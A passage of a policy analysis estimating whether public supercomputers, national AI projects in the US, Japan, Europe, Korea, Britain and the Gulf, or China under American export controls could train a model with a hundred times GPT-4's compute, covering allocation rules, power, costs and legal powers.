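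Each Frontier node has four accelerators and can do about 2.2e18 FLOP in an hour at 40% utilisation. The hundredfold run would need about 950 million node-hours, or 476 awards of 2 million each. All of Frontier's nodes provide about 82 million node-hours in a year. The run would take 19 years if INCITE gave it its entire share of Frontier.

One of the largest awards for 2026 gave a nuclear physics project 1.2 million node-hours on Aurora, 1 million on Frontier and 200,000 on Polaris, a smaller Argonne machine (INCITE, 2026). A more ordinary award gives an astrophysicist 470,000 node-hours on Frontier to study the gas between galaxies, according to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's list.

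A second Department of Energy programme, the ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge, distributes another 10 to 30% of the time. It accepts requests for up to three years, but projects must apply for renewal each year. According to insideHPC's *ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge Issues 2026 Call for Proposals* (2025), the programme reassigns a percentage of unused hours to other projects in November and March. A training team that spent its first months fixing faults could lose some of its hours before the main run began.

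In Europe, the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, a body of the European Union and participating countries, buys supercomputers and awards time on them through competitive calls. It has separate calls for AI companies, and awards typically last up to a year. In the Large AI Grand Challenge of 2024, four start-ups shared 8 million GPU-hours. The Latvian company Tilde used its 2 million hours on Finland's LUMI to train a model with 30 billion parameters. EuroHPC and German authorities each paid for about half of JUPITER and divide its time, so a team that wanted the whole machine would need both to agree.

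The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is even less suited to a large run, because it mainly gives researchers shares of other organizations' machines. The National Science Foundation started it as a pilot in 2024, with computers and cloud credits contributed by agencies and companies. The foundation is now setting up an operations centre to widen access, as Kelley (2026) reports in *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure*. Even an award of a million H100-hours, which would be very generous for a university group, would cover less than a thousandth of the 1.47 billion that the hundredfold run needs.

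The table compares some of these awards with the run, at 40% utilisation. It treats an Aurora node-hour as equal to a Frontier one because the two machines have similar mixed-precision scores and node counts.

| Award | Approximate FLOP | Awards needed for the run |
|---|---|---|
| INCITE, nuclear physics, 2026 | 5.2e24 | 400 |
| INCITE, top of the normal range on Frontier | 4.4e24 | 476 |
| INCITE, AuroraGPT, 2025 | 2.0e24 | 1,050 |
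| EuroHPC, Tilde on LUMI | 1.1e24 | 1,900 |

These rules make sense for science. INCITE's share of Frontier is enough for between 25 and 100 projects a year, so reviewers can back many ideas without knowing which will succeed. Giving the machine to a single training run would stop nearly all the other work and make the year's results depend on one team.

The way public supercomputers schedule jobs would also interrupt a long training run. Users submit jobs to a shared queue, and scheduling software starts each one when enough nodes are free. Centres commonly limit a job to a day or less, even if it uses thousands of nodes. INCITE favours projects that need a large part of the machine at once, but expects them to run in bursts. A training team would have to save the model's state at the end of each job, wait in the queue and start again. If it spent as much time waiting as training, the run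 would take twice as long.

Managers can bypass the queue by reserving nodes for one project, and a government can change the allocation rules for its own machines. The shortage of chips is a more basic obstacle to the hundredfold run than the rules, because neither step would make JUPITER seven times faster.

### What public machines have trained

Apertus is a good example of what a public centre can do when it commits to a model. Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released it in September 2025, along with the training code and the means to reconstruct the training data. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. The formula C = 6ND gives 6.3e24 FLOP, or about 30% of the estimated compute for GPT-4. A run with a hundred times GPT-4's compute would need about 333 times as much as Apertus.

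The team trained Apertus on Alps, using up to 4,096 of its GH200s, more than a third of the machine. The computing centre was a partner in the project, so the team did not have to win that time in an ordinary call for proposals. The wider Swiss AI Initiative had more than 10 million GPU-hours on Alps, which is large for a public AI project, but the hundredfold run would need about 150 times as much.

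The developers estimated that repeating the run would take about 90 days on 4,096 chips, including overheads. At that pace, the chips would average about 20% of their rated speed, half the 40% assumed above, partly because of time lost to interruptions. If a team on JUPITER did no better, the hundredfold run would take 14 years instead of seven.

AuroraGPT, a project at Argonne National Laboratory to build a language model for science, had to get computing time through the usual system. For 2025, Argonne lists an INCITE award to the project's leader, Rick Stevens, of 770,000 node-hours on Aurora and 150,000 on Polaris. Together these could supply about 2.0e24 FLOP, less than a third of what Apertus used. Press coverage in 2023 described plans for a trillion-parameter model. Training such a model at the Chinchilla ratio, with all its parameters active, would take 1.2e26 FLOP, or 60 times what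 the 2025 award could supply. The project could apply for more time each year, but with awards of that size it would need decades.

### Solstice

Solstice, planned for Argonne, would be the first public machine able to do the hundredfold run in a useful time. In October 2025, the Department of Energy said in *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* that Solstice would have 100,000 Blackwell GPUs and a smaller machine, Equinox, would have 10,000. In May 2026, NVIDIA said in *Powering the Next American Century* that Solstice would have 100,000 Rubin GPUs instead.

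| Version | 16-bit | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Equinox, 10,000 Blackwells | 6.7 years | 3.3 years |
| Solstice as announced, 100,000 Blackwells | 243 days | 122 days |
| Solstice as now planned, 100,000 Rubins | 152 days | 35 days |

NVIDIA's Ian Buck described the new Solstice as a 5,000-exaflop machine, five times as fast as every system on the TOP500 list combined. That is 50 quadrillion operations a second for each chip, which matches NVIDIA's rating for running finished models in 4-bit arithmetic. It is more than Rubin's 4-bit training speed and nearly three times its 8-bit speed. TOP500 scores measure 64-bit arithmetic, so the comparison is little help in judging training speed.

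Solstice is not yet running. Argonne National Laboratory's *Next-Generation AI Systems*, online in June 2026, lists both Solstice and Equinox as "in the planning stages", though NVIDIA said in May that Equinox, which will go into an existing building, was being set up. At 2.5 kilowatts per chip, Solstice would need about 250 megawatts, roughly six times Frontier's power. It would have to join the slow queue for large grid connections unless Argonne has spare capacity or its own power source.

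The funding is also uncertain. At about $59,000 each, the price implied by B200 rental rates, 100,000 Blackwell GPUs would cost $5.9 billion, nearly ten times as much as Frontier. After the first announcement, the supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood noted that it was unclear who was paying. Argonne calls the project a public-private partnership, so the department may have to share the machine with its partners.

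The other new public machines are smaller, or their plans are less definite. Lux, an AMD machine at Oak Ridge, opened in November 2026 (Amir, 2026, *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*). It is the first supercomputer of the Genesis Mission, the American government's programme to use AI in science. Los Alamos National Laboratory plans two machines, Mission and Vision, with Rubin chips (Department of Energy, 2026, *NNSA, LANL Codesign Next-Gen Supercomputers with Tech Partners*). EuroHPC has ordered LUMI-AI for €387 million (Kelly, 2026, *EuroHPC selects Bull to lead €387m Lumi-AI supercomputer contract*). If all of that went on chips at the B200's implied price, it would buy roughly 7,000.

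Companies already have machines like the original Solstice. One is the Blackwell cluster in Oracle's cloud that OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Goes Live on Oracle Cloud at Gigawatt Scale* (2026). If Argonne builds the Rubin version, the allocation rules will matter more than the number of chips. The 8-bit run would take the whole machine for 35 days, or about 10% of a year. The largest normal INCITE award, 2 million node-hours, is about 2.4% of a year's time on Frontier, so the run would need about four times that share.

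## Could a government mount a national project?

The American government could probably finish the hundredfold run in 2027 by paying a company that already has the chips. It would need new money from Congress, but very little compared with past national projects. A purpose-built public laboratory would not be ready until about the end of 2028. Among other governments, Japan has the plan closest to a national training project. The planned cluster could do the run in about four months but won't open until June 2028 at the earliest.

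### A project on the scale of Apollo

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" for artificial general intelligence its top recommendation. In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, written for Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) estimated what such a project could achieve. They assumed that the US government would start it, pool the private sector's AI chips, and spend as large a share of GDP as the country spent on the atomic bomb or the Moon landings.

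The Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of GDP at its peak, equal to about $122 billion a year today. NASA took 0.8% at the height of the Apollo programme, or $244 billion. Berg and Ho used the larger sum and supposed that the government spends it every year for three years. Hardware takes 80% of the money. An H100 gives 2.2 × 10¹⁰ 16-bit operations a second for each dollar, and each year's chips give 1.3 times as much as the last year's. The combined speed is

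0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × 244 × 10⁹ × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 1.7 × 10²² FLOP a second

The hardware would perform 1.2e29 FLOP over 100 days at 40% utilisation, with 8-bit numbers doubling the speed. A budget equal to the Manhattan Project's share of GDP would buy half as much computation.

Berg and Ho checked this against the chips that American companies were likely to buy anyway. They extended the trend in Nvidia's sales to get average hardware spending of $230 billion a year, close to the Apollo figure. Pooling those chips would give the government about 27 million H100-equivalents. Berg and Ho say these could do about 3e29 FLOP in 100 days. At 40% utilisation, however, they would do 1.8e29 in 8-bit arithmetic and 9e28 in 16-bit. The headline estimate of a 2e29 FLOP run by the end of 2027 is about right for 8-bit but roughly double what the chips could do in 16-bit.

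That is roughly a hundred times the 2.1e27 FLOP of the hundredfold run. A government that wanted only the hundredfold run could spend far less. The $2.9 billion of rent in the H100 example is about 0.01% of American GDP, or nine days of spending at the Manhattan Project's rate.

### How much power it would take

Berg and Ho estimate that 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts, somewhat more than New York City uses on average. This looks too low. They start from a server that holds eight H100s and draws 10.2 kilowatts, and they add 10% for cooling and other overheads, which makes 1.4 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, 27 million H100s would draw 37.9 gigawatts. Newer chips do more work per watt, and Berg and Ho assume that this efficiency improves by 40% a year. But to reach 7.4 gigawatts, the average chip would have to be five times as efficient as an H100, which would take nearly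 five years of such improvement.

Their assumptions for the power figure also include 40% utilisation. If they multiplied the power by 0.4, the average chip only has to be twice as efficient as an H100 to match their figure. That takes two years of improvement, which is much more plausible for a fleet bought over several years, so they very probably did multiply by 0.4. This is a mistake, because a chip that reaches 40% of its rated speed still draws most of its rated power while it moves data and waits. Without the multiplication, the project needs about 18.5 gigawatts.

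| | At 7.4 GW | At 18.5 GW |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the gas capacity planned for 2027 (8.8 GW) | 84% | 210% |
| Extra power for a single site at Abilene, as a share of Texas's capacity | 2.6% | 9.7% |
| Extra power for a single site at Homer City, as a share of Pennsylvania's capacity | 6% | 29% |
| Cost of the generating plant, at the same price per gigawatt | $8 billion | $20 billion |

Berg and Ho concluded that power would not limit the project, since gas plants already on order for 2027 could supply all the power it needed at one site. At 18.5 gigawatts, a single site no longer works, and the government would probably have to split the run between many sites, as in Epoch AI's later 23-site design. The hundredfold run does not have this problem because it needs only 0.86 gigawatts, even on H100s.

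### What has happened since

The hardware forecast has held up well. The four largest builders of data centres plan to make capital investments of up to three times the Apollo figure in 2026, though some of the money is for land and buildings and some will be spent abroad. The five leading labs had about 6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI expected the two largest users to quadruple their computing power in 2026. American companies could well own a total of 27 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027.

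However, nobody has pooled the chips, and nobody has trained a model with anything close to 2e29 FLOP. The largest known run, GPT-6 Astra, is estimated to have used less than 1/200 of that. A 100-day run that ends in December 2027 would have to start that September. Berg and Ho concede that developers need time for experiments and trial runs before each increase in scale. Their example is GPT-4.5, which took more time and effort than OpenAI expected. A 200-fold jump in nine months is very unlikely.

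They also concede that a project of this size would raise the price of chips. Prices have already risen steeply without one. They worry that a government might start such a project only in a war, perhaps over Taiwan, where TSMC is based. In that case the chips already in American data centres might be the only ones available, which would make pooling them more attractive and growth much harder.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that officials in Washington would be asking by 2026 or 2027 whether they needed a government project. President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" in October 2026 after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Its job is to coordinate federal efforts. Trump did not say what powers it would have, according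 to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026).

### Emergency powers

To speed up such a project, an American president would probably use the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 to supply the Korean War. The act has three main parts, according to the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University. Title I lets the president put certain orders ahead of all others. Title III lets the president fund new production through loans, subsidies and similar help. Title VII contains miscellaneous powers, including the one President Biden used to make AI companies report on their training runs.

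Congress has to keep renewing the Defense Production Act. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) mentions no extension past September 2026, but the administration was still announcing awards under the act in October.

How much the act helps depends on what the government asks for. The government could buy computing time from a cloud company, hire a lab to train the model, build its own lab, or take over chips that companies already have.

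### Buying time from a cloud

Renting a cluster is legally the simplest option. Most large clusters have tenants on long contracts, but a priority order under Title I of the Defense Production Act would put the government ahead of them. Rozenshtein, a law professor, describes such orders as routine in defence procurement, including for software and IT services. Cloud companies already sell chip time, so the government would be ordering an existing product.

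Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator (2024) similarly proposed that a president use the act to buy GPUs ahead of other customers, pay for them from the act's own fund, and set up a public cloud.

The Defense Production Act fund is too small for the hundredfold run, and the administration has been spending it on energy. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that Congress provided $1 billion in 2025, which remains available until September 2027. The awards it lists include up to $425 million for coal plants, $75 million for a coal export terminal, $50 million for power lines and $42 million for a gas pipeline. Those awards would leave about $408 million, before an unspecified sum for a Texas refinery. At October's price of $2.74 an hour, that would pay for about 150 million H100-hours, a tenth of what the run needs, and Congress would have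 to fund the rest.

Some people would oppose using the act this way. In *The Defense Production Act*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) complains that presidents of both parties have turned a wartime law into a general tool for subsidising favoured industries. The energy awards give this complaint some support, since Republican congressmen in contested races appeared at two of the announcements.

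A government that rents chips also has to find people who can use them. The chips would be in a commercial building run by the provider's staff, which would make a secret project harder to conceal.

### Hiring a lab

A contract with a company such as OpenAI or Google would give the government both the team and the machines. The training run would use only about a tenth of the chips OpenAI is forecast to have. The government would have to offer OpenAI more than it could gain in revenue or research by using those chips for something else, but the work could start as soon as they agreed on terms.

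AI companies might not agree to take part. In February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, which would not let the Pentagon use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Title I of the act lets the government make companies accept contracts, as well as give its orders priority. Rozenshtein finds the power to compel contracts broad on paper and largely untested. The regulations normally let a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. He thinks the government could plausibly demand Claude without the contractual restrictions, because that would be the same product on different terms. Forcing Anthropic to retrain Claude would be harder to defend, because a retrained model looks like a new product.

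By the same reasoning, an order to train a new model would be legally weak. The government could point out that the act's definition of services includes developing critical technology. The company could reply that Congress never clearly authorised such an order, and that the company's training choices are speech protected by the First Amendment. Rozenshtein expects that a company would comply under protest, since refusal carries criminal penalties, and ask a court for an emergency stay. Courts can grant one within days, so a 100-day training run might well stop partway.

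Threatening to use the power may be more useful to the government than using it. Other leading AI companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work by the time Hegseth made his threat. The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* reports that a senior defence official on the Super Intelligence Force promises to use export controls and other executive tools against companies that refuse.

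Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues for a larger version of the contract route. The United States, its allies and the companies would train frontier models together, starting with a pilot project and merging the remaining efforts into it later. Belfield thinks this would be more legitimate and less open to misuse than a project run by one company or one state. One of his reasons is that runs of about 2e29 FLOP will cost hundreds of billions of dollars, more than almost any company can pay. That reason doesn't apply to the hundredfold run, which several companies can easily afford. He also acknowledges that the case weakens if algorithms improve a great deal, which they have.

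Secrecy is a problem here too. Belfield cites a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND. In 2024 no AI company had reached level three, which would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal insiders. Keeping out a hostile state takes level five. Anthropic has decided to delay its next training run, partly to protect its models better against theft, which suggests that the security work is unfinished. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that Washington should treat the labs' security as its own responsibility rather than a private business decision.

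### Building a public laboratory

A government with its own laboratory would decide who works there, what they train and who sees the result. It would also wait longest, until about the end of 2028.

Title I could shorten the queue for equipment, much as the Manhattan Project's top priority rating, AAA, put its orders first. A president can't command TSMC in Taiwan or SK Hynix in South Korea, but he could tell Nvidia, an American company, to serve the government before its other customers. That would be enough, because 152,000 Rubins are a small part of what Nvidia sells. The act could also help with electricity. Trump has already declared transformers and transmission lines essential to national defence. The $50 million for power lines supports a two-year project that should add 290 megawatts of transmission capacity in Virginia and West Virginia. For comparison, Solstice, the machine planned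 for Argonne, would need about 250 megawatts.

Money and politics are harder to speed up. Congress approves most funds one year at a time, and federal purchasing rules usually require competing bids, after which losing bidders can challenge the award. The laboratory would open just as the next president takes office, in January 2029. New presidents can cancel their predecessors' AI policies, as Trump did when he revoked Biden's reporting rules in January 2025. A contract that a company can complete in 100 days carries much less of this risk.

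### Taking over private chips

Title I also lets the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities" for national defence. The government used this power in the Korean War to ration metals such as copper and aluminium. According to James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein quotes, presidents have barely used it since.

The government would need only one large site for a few months to do the hundredfold run. Reserving a site by order would be far milder than nationalising a company, and the act's broad wording gives the order some legal support. The company would have to turn away customers and would sue. The chips would also be of limited use to the government without the company's engineers.

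Permanent seizure would probably need a new law. The act's three main parts, as the Mercatus Center describes them, contain no general power to seize property, although Berg and Ho assume that the act lets a president requisition power plants. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not take over the country's steel mills without authority from Congress.

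Some writers want Congress to go that far. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) urges the American left to expropriate the AI companies, which he regards as deeply dangerous and increasingly entangled with the security services. The government already practises a milder form of public ownership. In *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State*, Klaassen (2026) counts 40 companies in which it holds shares, and criticises the purchases as attempts to gain control with no plan to sell. A minority stake in a lab would give the government influence, but hardly enough to commandeer the lab's chips for three months.

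### The Genesis Mission

The largest American programme, the Genesis Mission, is much less ambitious than anything Berg and Ho had in mind. Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025 to speed up science with AI. The order named no budget (Converge Digest, *The Genesis Mission*). In July 2026 the government announced more than $5 billion for the mission and said over 15 agencies were involved (White House, *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission*, 2026). That is about 4% of one year's spending at the Manhattan Project's rate.

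The mission divides its money among many teams. It made 278 awards in July, and the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) puts the first-year total at 297 projects. Twelve of the newest are larger, second-phase projects. Graham's *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (2026) reports that these twelve share $159 million, or about $13 million each. A team that spent its whole share renting H100s at $2 an hour would get less than half a per cent of the chip-hours the hundredfold run would need.

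Companies have promised much more. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that 11 of them pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits in October, including $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI. If the full amount were spent on renting H100s at October's price, it would cover about 60% of the run. But part of the $2.4 billion is software, and the companies can value their own products as they like. Microsoft's earlier pledge of $60 million likewise included $20 million of engineering help, along with $40 million in cloud credits over three years, according to *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026). The credits are also for many separate groups of scientists.

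Even at this size, the programme has caused arguments about money. Its head, Darío Gil, has denied reports that his office is diverting research funds to it (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). A frontier training run costing several billion dollars would take most of the mission's budget, so funding it would require either a separate appropriation or cancelling many projects.

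### Japan's FRONTia

Japan is trying to build a family of models through a single company, Noetra, on a single machine. Forty-four Japanese firms, including SoftBank, Sony, NEC and Honda, set up Noetra for this purpose. The project is called FRONTia, according to Cawley's *Nvidia is building the world's first 'national AI'* (2026). Noetra plans to install 27,500 Rubin GPUs in Sakai, near Osaka. It wants to show a first model in the 2026 fiscal year, add images and sound, and by 2030 have a system that can direct robots, factories and vehicles, according to 台灣產經新聞網's *日本44家巨頭結盟共組「Noetra」，斥資兆圓打造國家級AI平台，確立技術主權！* (2026).

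Japan's government promised up to 1 trillion yen, about $6.2 billion, over five years. Chen (2026), in *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative*, reports that 387.3 billion yen of this was for fiscal 2026, with the rest depending on progress. This condition protects taxpayers, but it leaves Noetra unsure of the later payments when it orders its chips.

The expected cost has since risen to 1.8 trillion yen because memory has become more expensive and the yen has fallen. The government will pay nearly all of the increase. 孙 (2026), citing Nikkei Asia and Reuters, says in *日本投资“AI国家队”成本激增* that the state pays for the GPUs and the research, while the 44 companies have put in only about 1 billion yen. Construction should start in April 2027, and the cluster should open in June 2028.

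If the government refused to pay more than the original trillion yen and Noetra cut its order in proportion, Noetra would have about 15,300 chips. The hundredfold run would then take seven and a half months in 8-bit arithmetic instead of about four, which is still just within the nine-month limit on useful training time.

Kazuo Hiyane of the Mitsubishi Research Institute thinks that fewer than 30,000 GPUs are far too few to develop a trillion-parameter model for robots. This is compatible with the calculation above, because pretraining is only part of the work. Pretraining a model of that size at the Chinchilla ratio would occupy the cluster for only about a week, but Hiyane points out that Noetra will also need GPUs to process and label video, generate artificial data and run simulations, and that other Japanese developers will want some to adapt the models. The hundredfold run would leave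 no GPUs for any of this for four months, and Noetra has not announced any plan for such a run.

### Europe, South Korea, Britain and the Gulf

In 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for up to five "AI gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips. Solstice would have the same number, so one gigafactory with the same type of chip could do the run just as quickly. If all five are built, the fund provides €4 billion a site, less than the roughly $5.9 billion that 100,000 Blackwells alone would cost, so private investors would have to add a lot. The Commission has talked of models with hundreds of trillions of parameters. Training even a 100-trillion-parameter model, with all parameters active, would take 1.2e30 FLOP at the Chinchilla ratio, 570 times as much as the hundredfold run. The sites would also serve many companies and universities, and a single run would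 have to displace their work.

In 2025 South Korea's government spent about 1.46 trillion won (roughly $1 billion) on some 13,000 GPUs, then agreed with Nvidia on a plan to bring more than 250,000 to the country. About 50,000 of those are for public use, and companies such as Samsung and Hyundai get most of the rest. The government also chose five teams to compete at training Korean models from scratch. One of them, at SK Telecom, built a model with 519 billion parameters, of which 33 billion are active. Training such a model on 15 trillion tokens, the number used for Apertus, would take 3e24 FLOP, a 700th of the hundredfold run. The 50,000 public GPUs could handle a much larger run if they were Blackwells in one cluster, but dividing them among rival teams makes a very large run impossible.

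Britain's public machines are far smaller. Isambard-AI in Bristol, which opened fully in 2025, has 5,448 GH200s and would take 31 years to do the run in 16-bit arithmetic. The government wants twenty times as much public computing power by 2030. Twenty Isambards would still take a year and a half, or nine months in 8-bit.

The Gulf states have money and energy but need American permission to buy chips. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 of Abu Dhabi and Humain of Saudi Arabia to buy up to 35,000 Blackwell chips each. With that many chips and 8-bit arithmetic, either company could do the hundredfold run in a little under a year. Abu Dhabi is also building a campus for up to 5 gigawatts of data centres, which could hold several runs of this size at once, but OpenAI and other American companies are to use much of it. The best-known model from an Abu Dhabi state institute,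 Falcon 180B of 2023, took 3.8e24 FLOP to train.

| Programme | Chips | Run in 16-bit | Run in 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Solstice | 100,000 Rubins, planned | 152 days | 35 days |
| European Union, one gigafactory | about 100,000 Rubins or Blackwells, planned | 152–243 days | 35–122 days |
| Japan, FRONTia | 27,500 Rubins, planned for 2028 | 553 days | 126 days |
| South Korea, public share | about 50,000, if all Blackwells in one cluster | 486 days | 243 days |
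| G42 or Humain, November 2025 licences | up to 35,000 Blackwells each | 694 days | 347 days |
| Britain, Isambard-AI | 5,448 GH200s, running | 31 years | 15 years |

The United States, the European Union, Japan and South Korea could therefore each reach 2.1e27 FLOP within nine months on their planned machines, if they build them, use 8-bit arithmetic and give one team the whole machine. Japan is the most likely to give one team the whole machine, because Noetra is a single developer with its own cluster. Of the four, only the United States could also commission the model from a domestic lab that already has enough chips.

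## Could China do it under export controls?

China probably has enough chips for the hundredfold run, but they are scattered. In early 2026, Chinese companies could use about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, more than four times the 614,000 the run needs for 100 days. Over a third of that computing power was in data centres abroad, and a new American rule threatens Chinese access to it. To do the run before 2028, the Chinese state would probably have to take about half the AI chips inside the country from their current users.

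### What the United States restricts

American export controls cover finished chips, chipmaking machines, high-bandwidth memory and, since 19 November 2026, the remote use of chips in other countries. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides who gets a licence.

The chip rules have changed almost every year. In October 2022, BIS restricted sales of Nvidia's A100 and other advanced chips. Nvidia then designed two chips for China, the A800 and H800, which calculated about as fast as the A100 and H100 but had slower links to other chips. BIS restricted those in October 2023, and Nvidia replaced them with the H20, which has fast memory but only about 15% of the H200's arithmetic speed. In April 2025, the US government began requiring a licence for the H20. It lifted that restriction in July, and China then restricted H20 imports.

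In January 2026 BIS relaxed the rules for the H200, which does arithmetic as fast as an H100. BIS now reviews applications for such chips case by case instead of presuming refusal, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. The rule limits shipments of a product to China to half of those to American users, and an outside laboratory must test every shipment (Federal Register, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s, so few of these chips may arrive. The faster Blackwell chips remain off limits. In May BIS confirmed that Chinese companies' subsidiaries need licences wherever they are (Crowell & Moring, 2026).

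The controls on chipmaking machines also date from October 2022. BIS extended them to more types of equipment in 2023 and refined the limits on Americans helping advanced Chinese factories, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) followed in December 2024.

The newest rule covers rented computing power, and BIS (2026) describes its aim as bringing remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is a total processing performance of 12 million, which is measured by multiplying a chip's rated speed in trillions of operations a second by the number of bits in each number,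 then adding up the chips. An H100's is 989 × 16, or about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. The hundredfold run would take more than 220 years on that many chips.

A Chinese company can't avoid the threshold by renting 700 chips at each of several linked data centres, because the rule counts those chips together. Data centres that already serve large Chinese customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Shipping chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil now requires a licence too, unless an American company will use them.

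Congress may go further. On 3 December, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding three chip bills to the annual defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal writes that Scott's approval was the last one needed to attach them, though Congress has yet to pass the package.

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, restrict remote access by statute, and give Congress 30 days to block other licences.
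- The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips shipped abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking machines by the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and require American permission to service restricted machines in China.

The AI Overwatch Act would change little for the training run at first, since exporting Blackwell chips to China is already banned. It would mainly stop a president from relaxing that ban, as BIS relaxed the one on the H200.

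### Counting China's chips

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, by Aqib Zakaria, adds up the chips from each source. The times below assume that all the chips from a source run in one cluster at 40% utilisation.

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Time for the run, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 133 days |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1,345,000 | 136 days |
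| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | 68 days |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | 60 days |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | 22 days |

A separate ChinaTalk article estimated the computing power Chinese companies need to train and serve their models, also at 2.8 million. The agreement is encouraging but partly luck, since both estimates involve a lot of guesswork. For comparison, OpenAI alone had about 1.74 million at the end of 2025.

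**Legal imports** are the best-documented source of computing power, because Nvidia and AMD report their sales. Nearly half of the legally imported computing power is in 1.5 million H20s, which run models well but are poor at training them. The training run would need 4.1 million H20s for 100 days. The 116,000 H800s are much better suited to training, but they would take almost a year and a half to finish the run in 16-bit arithmetic.

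**Smuggled chips** may be more numerous than Zakaria thinks. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled through 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI used two methods. First, it collected indictments and press investigations, which allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents left legitimate channels, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. Its central guess is that investigators detect a quarter of the smuggling, and this method gave 530,000. Second, it multiplied the number of black-market sellers in China by their likely sales, which gave 700,000.

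In the largest case, American prosecutors accuse several employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to a front company that was sending them on to China. In another case, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 GPUs, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites.

Trade records suggest that Malaysia is a major route for smuggled chips. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia between April 2024 and June 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Stewart, in the October 2026 issue of *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the prices per server match those of AI servers, which is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips but doesn't prove it. At the prices in Epoch AI's list of cases, the $3.2 billion difference would buy roughly 130,000 to 180,000 H100-equivalents,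 or up to 29% of what the run needs. Some of these are probably already counted in the 660,000.

Much of this trade is in small lots, so it is a poor way to build a huge cluster. One seller told reporters that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and institutes bought 56 restricted chips in seven months, with the purchases hidden inside larger contracts. Nvidia also doesn't repair smuggled chips.

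**Rented chips** are the largest and least certain source. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, uses a big Oracle site in Johor, Malaysia, and Alibaba and Tencent have projects elsewhere in Southeast Asia. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (2026) puts the world's stock of rentable chips at about 9 million H100-equivalents, enough for Chinese companies to have rented more than Zakaria estimated.

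The distance to China seems unlikely to stop Chinese companies from using these chips for large training runs. During training, the chips exchange data with each other, and an engineer in Beijing only has to start the job and watch it. Zakaria doubts that such runs are feasible, on the grounds that signals take too long to travel to China, but the number of chips at each site and the new American rule matter much more than that delay.

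### What limits Chinese factories

Huawei makes most of China's AI chips. Zakaria counts 650,000 of its Ascend 910Cs, equivalent to about 500,000 H100s, and 600,000 older 910Bs, equivalent to 200,000. Nine smaller companies account for the other 200,000 H100-equivalents.

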